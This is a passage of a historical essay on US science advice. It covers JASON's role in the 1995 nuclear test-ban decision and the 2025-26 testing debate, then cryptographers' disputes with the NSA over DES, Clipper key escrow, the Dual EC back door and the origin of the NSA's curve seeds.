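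JASON therefore chooses who gives the advice, while its sponsors choose the questions and usually decide who sees the answers. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then sponsored the group, wanted to pick three new members. JASON refused, DARPA stopped sponsoring it, and a more senior Pentagon office took over the funding.

JASON chooses its own members, which the Federation of American Scientists values because officials cannot skew a study by appointing political allies. This doesn't make the members neutral. The physicist Steven Weinberg helped write a 1967 JASON study that found nuclear weapons would be of little use in Vietnam, and later admitted that he would not have taken part if he had expected a different conclusion. Choosing its own members also doesn't protect JASON's work from misuse. The government adopted the sensor barrier JASON had proposed for Vietnam, and a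 leader of that study came to regret it.

### What a small test can show

President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992. The next spring the weapons laboratories proposed more tests, and Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, had to decide whether to approve them. Frank von Hippel, who co-wrote *Advice and Dissent*, attended a meeting to brief her. In *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (Arms Control Today, 2019), he attributes his invitation to having once met her at a dinner, to an anti-testing memo that the activist Daniel Ellsberg had passed to incoming officials, or to both. O'Leary stopped the tests against the laboratories' wishes. In an account for PBS, von Hippel wrote that the same meeting also led to the idea of an expensive research programme to preserve the laboratories' skills and funding without testing.

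By 1995 the government wanted a permanent treaty, but its officials disagreed about whether the treaty should allow very small explosions. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) examined each type of weapon due to stay in the stockpile and asked how much tests of various sizes would add to confidence in it. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, chaired the group of 14, which included Garwin, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and experienced weapons designers such as Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos.

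Their answer depends on how a modern warhead works. In the first stage, called the primary, high explosive squeezes a plutonium core and starts a fission explosion. In a step called boosting, a little deuterium and tritium gas inside the core then begins to fuse and releases a burst of neutrons, which greatly increases the fission. A boosted primary is powerful enough to ignite the second stage, which produces most of the yield. A test too small to reach boosting therefore leaves out the step needed to ignite the second stage.

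| Size of test, in TNT equivalent | What it could show | JASON's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No self-sustaining chain reaction | How weapons materials behave under explosive shock | Useful, and a treaty should permit it |
| Under 4 pounds | Whether an accidental detonation could produce a nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission that comes before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
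| About 500 tons | Whether boosting begins properly | Some value, but only if tests continue indefinitely |
| More than about 10,000 tons | Whether the primary reaches full yield and ignites the second stage | Possibly necessary to certify the repair of a very serious fault |

The technical case was strongest for the 500-ton tests. If boosting began normally in such a test, designers could extrapolate to the full yield with some confidence. But the main worry was about warheads decades later, after workers had replaced ageing parts with new ones made by different processes. Testing the existing warheads for a few years would give no direct evidence about the rebuilt ones. The tests would have to continue for as long as the weapons were in service, and a treaty that allowed this would not be a comprehensive ban.

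JASON thought there were better ways to spend the effort. Each type of warhead has a performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield its primary is expected to give and the lowest yield it needs to give. The laboratories could widen that margin by adjusting the boost gas or replacing it more often. They could also inspect old warheads more closely and study how materials age. JASON's confidence rested on more than 1,000 past American tests, about 150 of them on modern types in the previous 20 years. JASON also assumed that the country would design no new warheads. If the government dropped that policy, it could not use the study to show that tests were unnecessary.

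### Clinton chooses zero

JASON finished its summary on 3 August 1995, and eight days later Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. For the previous 18 months, his negotiators had defended an exception for "hydronuclear" tests, which have yields equivalent to less than four pounds of TNT and which JASON considered unnecessary.

Robert Bell, a National Security Council official, explained the choice in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that no tests would be needed once the new research programme, stockpile stewardship, was fully running in about ten years, but they had disagreed about the years before then. The Pentagon wanted the right to test repairs at yields of up to 500 tons if a grave fault appeared in an indispensable weapon. Bell said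 other countries were very unlikely to accept this. Clinton instead promised that if such a fault appeared, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty under a clause that lets a country leave to protect its supreme national interests.

JASON had recommended relying on the same clause. Its findings also showed a weakness in the Pentagon's proposal, because a fault that serious might require a test 20 times larger than the exception would have allowed.

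The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers, while Bell insisted that the final recommendation was unanimous and nobody had been overruled. Both accounts can be true, because the Pentagon did not get its exception but then endorsed a package that dealt with the same danger in another way.

The laboratories also got something in return for their consent. They had opposed O'Leary in 1993, but in August 1995 Clinton said their directors had assured him they could maintain the deterrent without tests. An outside review had recently recommended that Livermore concentrate on non-proliferation, and O'Leary had leaned towards phasing out its weapons work. According to Physics Today, she changed her mind that September, when Clinton signed a directive calling all three weapons laboratories essential to maintaining the stockpile under a test ban. By 1999 stewardship cost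 $4.5 billion a year.

The JASON study probably had only a modest effect on the decision. Clinton had strong diplomatic reasons to reject 500-ton tests whatever the physicists thought. France had announced its own move towards zero the day before, and China had repeatedly said it would accept zero. The study more plausibly helped to eliminate the hydronuclear exception, since it left little technical reason for keeping one. Officials were already debating the question, and JASON gave them a detailed set of reasons, but Bell did not mention the group and Clinton cited the laboratory directors. JASON also endorsed the stewardship programme, which the government used to carry out the policy, but did not invent it.

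That endorsement drew criticism at the time. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a review of JASON's earlier stewardship study written for a citizens' group, Mello (1995) objected that the Energy Department had not asked which projects were essential or worth their cost. He also argued that the panel was not independent, because Drell and many others had close ties to the department. The first complaint identifies a real weakness of advice under contract. The second is less damaging to the 1995 study, because scientists eager to please the laboratories would be unlikely to have started by dismissing tests the laboratories had wanted.

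### The Senate says no

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change. In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked him to hold hearings, and one of them threatened to block the Senate's business. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, who already had enough votes to defeat the treaty, then surprised the Democrats by offering an almost immediate vote.

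The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes the 12 days that followed. The Senate held three days of hearings and allowed 18 hours of debate, whereas the ABM Treaty had received 18 days on the floor. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 32 Nobel laureates in physics supported ratification. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, argued that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without tests, that the ban would be permanent, and that stewardship would not be fully working for another ten years.

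The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified to senators on 7 October that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the programme's success. When Senator Carl Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty as long as Congress paid for stewardship in full and the Senate adopted six safeguards, including the promise about withdrawal. The next day they clarified in a joint statement that they were confident a sustained programme could maintain the deterrent. Physics World's *US rejects nuclear test ban treaty* (1999) fairly counts them among the experts whose advice the Senate ignored, but it makes their support sound firmer than it was.

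Both sides then tried to avoid a vote. Sixty-two senators said they preferred a delay, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few conservatives who wanted to defeat the treaty objected. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, which needed 67 votes for ratification. Forty-eight senators, including four Republicans, voted in favour, 51 voted against and one voted "present".

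The evidence had barely changed since 1995, but winning over the Senate was much harder than winning over Clinton. He already wanted a treaty and needed to know that he could safely sign one. His officials had months to turn the experts' doubts into conditions, which included money for the laboratories and, for the Pentagon, a way out of the treaty. The treaty's supporters in the Senate had less than two weeks and could offer only one amendment. They also needed two-thirds of the votes, so 34 opponents could block it. Clinton complained that many Republicans had committed themselves before hearing a single witness, and Lott's confidence in his vote count on 1 October supports that complaint.

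A senator could also reasonably accept all of this evidence and still refuse a permanent commitment, because JASON and the directors were most confident about the existing weapons, and JASON acknowledged that changes in ageing parts might reduce confidence later. Many opponents seem to have taken roughly this position, since they continued to support the moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). Verification was also a problem. Clinton himself had conceded in 1995 that existing monitors would not reliably detect very small tests.

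The laboratories' earlier lobbying may have hurt the treaty too. Someone at O'Leary's meetings in 1993 pointed out that the Senate might not ratify a ban if nobody carried out the safety and reliability tests, because the laboratories had argued so hard for them.

The advice did not secure a treaty, but the testing moratorium it supported continued under Clinton and his successors, including George W. Bush, who as a candidate had opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium.

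### The cancelled contract

On 28 March 2019, days before JASON's five-year contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new one and told MITRE to close the programme by the end of April. The Pentagon offered to pay for a single study. When Aftergood asked why, the research office responsible would not discuss it. The Pentagon later said that it wanted to save money and no longer needed an open-ended arrangement, according to Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019). Critics answered that the group could not survive on occasional contracts.

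The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's warheads, rescued the panel so that JASON could finish the studies it was doing for the agency. In June the NNSA gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, and in January 2020 it extended the arrangement for up to a year.

Congress then directed the Pentagon to use JASON on a continuing basis. The Pentagon requested no money for this, but Congress authorised $3 million for the panel's overheads anyway. These sums are tiny for the Defense Department, so cost alone is a weak explanation for the decision. The Navy had also recently abolished its own long-standing research advisory committee, which makes the decision look more like a general loss of interest in outside advice than a reaction to any one report. JASON survived because it had several customers, whereas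 PSAC had only one, and no other agency could take it on when Nixon turned against it.

JASON was still active in the spring of 2026. That May, the Pentagon invited organisations to express interest in managing the group, which it described as having about 70 members and meeting at least four times a year. The notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gave 27 August 2026 as the end of MITRE's contract and restricted the work to certain non-profit and university centres because the research had to be unbiased. The notice shows that the Pentagon planned to keep the panel, but inviting interest is only an early step towards a new contract.

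### One board instead of two

The Pentagon's official advisory boards have fared differently. On 29 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered the merger of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The department has since appointed 33 people to the resulting Science, Technology and Innovation Board, and Hegseth approves the appointments. The department says the new board will replace "competing recommendations" with fast, coherent guidance. Having two boards can waste time, but it also gives a leader an easy way to find out that the experts disagree.

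The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the ethical principles for AI that the Innovation Board proposed and the Pentagon adopted in 2020 (Washington Technology, *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, 2026). Other agencies have cut advisers, and *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of volunteer experts since President Trump returned to office.

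### Trump's instruction to test

On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The NNSA, which would have to carry out any explosive test, had no warning.

Trump's own appointees had already advised against testing. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, told senators in April that he would not recommend explosive tests. Three weeks before the announcement, David Beck, the nominee to run the agency's weapons programmes, said there was no technical need for them (Salem, 2025, *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing*). The day after the announcement, Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command US nuclear forces, said he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal. Even Robert Peters of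 the Heritage Foundation agreed that a test was unnecessary for the time being.

In November, CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* reported that Williams, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and laboratory officials planned to talk Trump out of explosive testing. A department spokesman disputed this. CNN's sources said that a scientifically useful test would take at least 36 months to prepare. The government could set off a nuclear explosion sooner, but only as a political signal. Wright said publicly that the planned tests were "system tests" without nuclear explosions.

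A minority of experts still hold that only nuclear explosions can prove ageing warheads reliable. Some compare the present system to putting a new aircraft into service without flying it. The comparison would fit a new warhead, but designers tested the types now in service, and the open question is how much ageing and replacement parts have changed them. Jill Hruby, who ran the NNSA before Williams, says low-yield tests would provide some information but are not needed for stewardship, which is close to what JASON found in 1995.

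Trump's stated reason was that he didn't want the United States to be the only country that doesn't test, not that its weapons might be unreliable. His administration has accused Russia and China of secret low-yield explosions, which both deny. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb had similarly depended on what the Soviets could do. When Senator Jacky Rosen questioned him in May 2026, Wright said that reliability did not require explosive testing but that the president might have other reasons for it.

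In March 2026 the State Department's top arms control official had also declined to rule out full-scale underground tests. The advisers may have helped steer Trump's order towards something less drastic, but a useful test takes so long to prepare that none could have happened by then anyway. On 30 September the NNSA set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada, which NNSA (2026) said was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

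## Cryptographers and the US government, 1975 to 2000

The cryptographers who challenged the US government in the last quarter of the century were outsiders, unlike most of the physicists who advised on nuclear weapons, who worked for the government or held its security clearances. Until the 1970s, nearly all American expertise in making and breaking codes was at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Officials could take their questions about encryption to the NSA and did not need advice from professors.

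But the outsiders had an advantage that Oppenheimer and Teller lacked, because anyone with a computer, or the money to build one, could test a claim about a cipher, while only a weapons laboratory could test one about a hydrogen bomb. Such tests answered the main technical question in both of the period's big disputes, though one answer took 22 years.

### The 56-bit key

In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, invited designs for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It chose one from IBM. OTA, a research office that served Congress, noted that the bureau relied on the NSA's expertise throughout, and that some NSA staff had moved to the bureau's new computer security programme. In March 1975 the bureau published the design as the proposed Data Encryption Standard (DES).

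DES uses the same secret key, a string of 56 binary digits, or bits, to scramble and unscramble a message. Someone who has a scrambled message and part of the original text can try one key after another until the unscrambled message matches that text. There are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion, and each additional bit would double that number.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, thought the 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was too short. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls reasoning that the NSA would not want a standard it couldn't read, but would be badly embarrassed if caught endorsing a weak one. He reasoned that a sound cipher with a slightly short key would solve the agency's problem. Diffie first estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. He and Hellman later lowered the estimate to a $20 million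 machine that could do it in a day.

Diffie and Hellman calculated that a chip testing one key every microsecond would need about 2,280 years to try every key. A million such chips, each searching a different share of the keys, would need 20 hours, and on average would find the right one in ten. They put the cost at about $5,000 per key, which is roughly the cost of a $20 million machine spread over four or five years of use. They expected this to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years, and asked for a key of 128 to 256 bits.

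The bureau held a workshop on the question in August 1976, mostly with engineers from industry, and Diffie presented the design there. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, records the engineers' objections that existing chips took at least 40 microseconds per key and that fast ones would cost $50 or more each instead of $10. The report's summary concluded that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be working before 1990. Later in the report, the estimates for other machines are much less reassuring.

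| Machine | Cost | Time to try every key | Ready by | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's proposal | $20 million | 20 hours | Possible with current technology, they argued | Not given |
| Workshop's version of the same idea | $72 million | 20 hours | 1990 | 10–20% |
| Workshop's set of 20 smaller machines | $13.5 million | 3 months | 1982 | 60% |
| Machine that outsiders built in 1998 | Under $250,000 | 9 days | 1998 | Worked |

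The workshop's engineers thought that a foreign intelligence service could probably break DES by 1982 if it could wait a few weeks for each key. They also warned that a longer key might not fit on a single chip and could delay the standard by a year or two. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key.

The bureau issued DES in 1977 with its 56-bit key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be secure for at least five to ten years. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reported in Stanford's alumni magazine that, according to an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, the agency had tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and 56 was a compromise. Diffie and Hellman's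 machine would have searched every 48-bit key in under five minutes, and every 64-bit key in about seven months. Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, later acknowledged that the aim had been to protect companies from their competitors but not from a country making a dedicated effort, which was almost exactly what Diffie had guessed.

Some critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. IBM fed this suspicion by withholding some of its design criteria at the NSA's request. But according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), some of the changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened DES against a form of attack that few people outside the agency then knew about. Outside critics were right about the key length, which they could check with arithmetic, but mostly wrong about the rest of the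 design, where they had to guess.

DES became the world's most widely used cipher, and the argument about the length of its key lasted two decades. In the mid-1990s, the NSA estimated that a Cray supercomputer could search all the keys in 453 days. Blaze and Diffie answered that general-purpose supercomputers are a poor and expensive way to search for keys. Volunteers pooling their computers over the internet won a contest to find a DES key in 1997 after five months, and another in early 1998 after 39 days.

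The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, then built a machine out of custom chips for less than $250,000, by its own account. The machine tried 90 billion keys a second (Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*), and in July 1998 it found a key in 56 hours. This was a little lucky, since at that speed it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. The following January, with help from nearly 100,000 personal computers, it found another in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF (1999)).

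The machine ended the argument over whether anyone could afford to break DES. It doesn't show that Diffie and Hellman's cost estimate was right for 1976, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knew whether one of them had built such a machine earlier. The scientists who had promised five to ten years of security may well have been right. But banks were still using DES in 1998, long after those ten years were up, and a longer key in 1977 would have protected them from such a machine.

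### The attempt to restrain publication

Diffie and Hellman's more important contribution was public-key cryptography, which they published in 1976. In this technique, the key that encrypts a message is different from the one that decrypts it. A person can publish the encryption key and keep the decryption key secret, so strangers can write to each other securely without first meeting to exchange a key. The NSA already regarded the technique as classified.

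In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that such articles might break the laws on exporting weapons. Reporters discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, though the Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend Hellman, but warned that Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. Two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, had less legal protection, so Hellman presented their work at a conference that October while they stood silently on the stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

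The NSA also tried official means. *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999), a critical account by a privacy lawyer, reports that in 1978 the agency had secrecy orders placed on two inventors' patent applications. After the inventors went public, the agency withdrew the orders and called them mistakes. Inman wanted a law that would restrict cryptographic research much as the Atomic Energy Act restricted nuclear research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration was interested. He then turned to the American Council on Education, which represents universities. Its study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication.

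This voluntary review began in 1980. The National Research Council found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that the review seemed to have done no lasting damage to research. Inman later said that the system fell apart after about a decade, and Banisar wrote that by 1999 almost no cryptographers without NSA ties took part.

The researchers won this dispute fairly easily, because newspapers sympathised with academics who wanted to publish and the Constitution probably protected them. Hellman later had misgivings. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had listened to his ego, and that a documentary about the Manhattan Project made him see the danger of deciding what he wanted to do and then finding reasons for it. He still thought he would have done most of it again.

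The NSA kept more control over research grants, export licences and technical standards, where it didn't need public support. In 1987 Congress gave the job of setting civilian standards to the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But a 1989 agreement with NIST kept the NSA closely involved, and the two agencies later produced the most disputed of these standards.

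### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The White House announced the chip on 16 April 1993, and AT&T agreed to use it in the device instead of DES. In return, the government promised to buy many of the devices at over $1,000 each.

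Clipper used key escrow, an arrangement in which the state can obtain a copy of the key. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent "unit key". The government split a copy of the unit key into two shares and gave one each to NIST and the Treasury Department. Neither share was any use without the other.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new session key. They used it to encrypt the call with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret.
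3. The sending chip created a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), a short number for detecting errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all the chips and sent it ahead of the conversation.
4. The receiving chip checked the field and refused to decrypt the call unless the field was valid.
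5. Police tapping the line would record the field and the call. They would use the family key to read the serial number, then get the two shares of the unit key from the agencies. With the unit key they could recover the session key, and with that the conversation.

The government asked five outside experts to examine Skipjack. They reported that it would be 36 years before breaking it cost as little as breaking DES did then. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer, which adds 36 years if the cost of computing halves every 18 months. They were probably right, but most critics were more worried about the stored keys than about the cipher. Diffie objected that escrow brought back the trusted third party that public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. Others asked why criminals would choose the one system that the government had said it could read.

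Only two of the 320 comments that NIST received were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by policy analysts who favour strong encryption. More than three dozen experts, including Diffie and Hellman, asked President Clinton to drop the plan, and a petition against it collected over 50,000 signatures. NIST adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

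### Blaze's 65,000 tries

Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of a newer card with a similar escrow chip, and agreed to let him publish what he found. He used the samples to study how the chip stopped people from encrypting messages without sending a valid access field.

He found that the receiving chip could not check the part of the field that the police needed. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key. It could only test the checksum, which depended on the session key and on a number that changed with each transmission. The 16-bit checksum had 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string would pass about once in that many tries.

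A user who wanted to evade the police could therefore feed random strings to his own chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,000 tries on average. He would then send that string in place of the real field. The other person's chip would accept it, and Skipjack would encrypt the call as usual. Police who decrypted the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to more than four billion tries, but the field's other contents left no room for one in its 128 bits.

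The New York Times reported the finding on its front page in June 1994. NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had known that users could defeat the access field and had accepted this because doing so took "substantial time and trouble". This was a reasonable defence of the chip as a wiretapping tool, since a criminal prepared to run Blaze's search could have avoided Clipper by using different encryption. But the government was asking the public to trust a secret design on the word of its experts, and one outsider with a sample card had found a flaw in it.

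### From escrow to export licences

Only AT&T ever made a full product with the Clipper system, but the government did not give up on escrow. It could still put strong pressure on companies because the law classed encryption as a munition. American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a licence to export it and generally could not get one for keys longer than 40 bits. Many sold the same weak product everywhere to avoid making two versions. The 1998 machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

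Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to study encryption policy. The council's 1996 report concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable and would do more good than harm. It recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, that policy should follow the market more closely, and that the government should gradually relax export controls but not abolish them.

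That July the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys instead of government agencies, and started to call the scheme "key recovery". In October it offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. They would have to show progress every six months to keep their licences. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on it, and more than 50 eventually joined. In November Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's export rules.

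In May 1997 a group of cryptographers published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They examined whether anyone could safely build a system that gave the government access to encrypted data, leaving aside whether it should have that access. They concluded that such a system would substantially reduce security and greatly increase costs, and that building one on the necessary scale was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". Their objection applied to any design, whereas a better chip might have fixed the flaw Blaze had found.

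Other governments also declined to join. The OECD, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, published guidelines in 1997 that did not endorse escrow, and in October the European Commission explicitly rejected it. By the end of the year the administration had largely stopped pressing for key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that it would lift nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products of any key length.

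### What ended key escrow

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's finding the "final death blow" to Clipper. They credit a coalition of technical experts, privacy groups and companies with defeating the wider policy. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study from Royal Holloway, University of London, argue that the technology industry was the decisive part of this coalition. In their view, escrow failed because the industry convinced the administration that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government could get the keys to them.

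Their evidence comes mainly from interviews in early 2021 with 11 people who took part in the dispute. Some had lobbied for the industry and might be expected to think their lobbying worked. Two others are more persuasive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Dorothy Denning, who had served on the Skipjack panel and publicly defended Clipper, thought industry had perhaps the largest role. None of the 11 named Blaze's finding as the deciding factor. Blaze says only that it may have hastened Clipper's end. He says escrow would have failed anyway because it required expensive hardware when software could encrypt almost for free.

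The other explanations do less well.

- **The courts.** In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, but another in Washington dismissed a similar challenge to the export rules. Richard George, a former NSA official, considers the rulings the main cause. McConnell recalls that the papers sent to the president never mentioned them as relevant to escrow. Jarvis and Martin stop following the cases when escrow ended, so the courts may have mattered more to the export decision of 1999.
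- **Free software.** Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years without bringing charges. But most people found the program too hard to use, and McConnell says that policymakers treated it as "background noise".
- **Foreign competition.** An industry survey in 1993 counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. This supported the companies' case, but nobody tested their prediction that escrow would ruin sales. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, thinks that letting each country hold its own keys might have made escrow acceptable abroad, but adds that "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

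Jarvis and Martin are probably right that commercial arguments influenced officials most. They are less convincing when they say that technical arguments had at most a minor effect. They discount Blaze partly because escrow survived for three years after his paper. But escrow survived even longer after 26 large computer companies criticised Clipper in May 1993. The main change in 1997 was that foreign governments refused to take part, which made the industry's prediction much easier to believe.

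The companies were also more willing to compromise than the cryptographers. More than 50 of them joined the key recovery alliance in return for permission to export 56-bit encryption, although it's unclear how many meant to deliver key recovery. If the experts had kept quiet, the industry might have settled for some form of escrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology coordinated the 1997 study, and Jim Dempsey, who worked there at the time, says the study stopped officials from claiming that they knew what they were doing. He had an interest in thinking so, but no American official seems to have produced a design that answered the study's objections.

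The cryptographers couldn't have won alone either. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had a good technical case against DES, but IBM accepted the shorter key and the two men lost. Twenty years later cryptographers had Microsoft on their side. Baker says that Silicon Valley and the privacy groups usually win when they work together, and that the privacy groups are much weaker without the companies. Officials may also have needed escrow less than they claimed, since Denning says the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time.

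The cryptographers' largest influence was to change the question officials faced. When the NSA chose a key length for DES, it could still hope to decide how much security the public would have. By publishing public-key cryptography and defending their right to publish, academics made strong encryption available to companies and programmers everywhere. By 1997, McConnell's colleagues were asking why they should hold back American firms. The cryptographers probably also made a compromise on escrow harder to reach, so they deserve part of the credit for the decision. They had less effect on the arguments that persuaded officials, which were mostly about trade.

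Cryptographers also changed how the government carried out its policy. In 2001 NIST replaced DES with a cipher it had chosen through an open international competition in which anyone could try to break the candidates. The new cipher takes keys of 128 to 256 bits, the range Diffie and Hellman had asked for in 1976.

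## Encryption disputes in the United States, Britain and the European Union since 2007

NIST let anyone attack the candidates to replace DES, but it did not develop all its standards so openly. In 2006 it recommended four random number generators, which software uses to make encryption keys that nobody can guess. One of them, Dual EC, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the others and its output was slightly biased, so users had no clear reason to choose it.

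### The back door in Dual EC

At a conference in August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked for Microsoft, showed that Dual EC could contain a back door. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own rules of arithmetic. It is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work out the number from the result. In simplified form, the back door works like this:

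1. The generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and releases one coordinate of the result, minus 16 bits, as its random output.
2. It multiplies P by the same s to get its next secret number.
3. Suppose whoever chose the points made P equal to d times Q and kept d. They can recover the point sQ from one block of output by trying all 65,536 values of the missing bits.
4. They multiply that point by d. Since d × sQ is the same as s × dQ, the result is sP, which gives them the generator's next secret number. They can then predict everything it produces, including keys.

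NIST kept Dual EC in the standard for another six years. Shumow and Ferguson had shown that a back door was possible but could not show that anyone had kept d, and they said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Many cryptographers also assumed that nobody would use such a slow generator, although RSA Security, a large supplier of encryption software, had made it the default in one of its toolkits in 2004.

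In September 2013 the New York Times reported on leaked NSA documents which seemed to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked them. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, and it dropped Dual EC in April 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under the contract that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

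The 2007 warning eventually mattered, because reporters could use it to identify which standard the documents were about, and it left NIST with no technical defence. But officials acted only after a leak, and the delay did harm. In 2015 researchers found that someone had replaced Q in firewalls made by Juniper Networks with a point of their own. Whoever chose that point could have read traffic that the firewalls were protecting.

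### The unexplained seeds

The NSA also supplied the elliptic curves for a digital signature standard that the government adopted in 2000. A computer had derived each curve from a number called a seed, using a function that nobody could reverse to find a seed for a chosen curve. This was supposed to show that the NSA had not picked the curves, but if the agency knew of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a billion, it could have tried billions of seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA never explained how it chose the seeds, and this looked more suspicious after Dual EC.

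An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying to guess it. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had found where the seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

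This makes a back door in the curves much less plausible. The critics were reasonable to ask for an explanation, but their suspicion was probably wrong. The NSA could have avoided the dispute by recording how it made the seeds.

### Keys under doormats

In 2014 Apple began to encrypt iPhones in a way that it could not undo itself. James Comey, the director of the FBI, complained that investigators with a valid warrant were "going dark". He wanted a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data without the user's consent, which engineers call exceptional access.

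All 11 researchers who wrote the 1997 study of key recovery replied in July 2015, with four new colleagues, in *Keys Under Doormats*. The paper argued that the internet had become far more important since the 1990s and that exceptional access would now do more damage. Modern messaging systems delete each key after use so that a thief who steals one cannot read old messages, but an access rule would require someone to keep a means of decrypting them. It would also make systems more complicated and so more likely to contain mistakes. Whoever held the access keys would be an obvious target. That summer the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 20 million people from its personnel office. The researchers also asked how a company that gave keys to the US government could refuse them to China's.

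In October 2015 Comey told senators that the administration would not seek a law for the time being. The cryptographers had given good reasons not to, and three former senior security officials had publicly supported them in July. But politics probably mattered more. In an email that August, which the Washington Post obtained, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, Robert Litt, called the legislative environment very hostile and suggested that it could change after a terrorist attack in which encryption had hindered the police.

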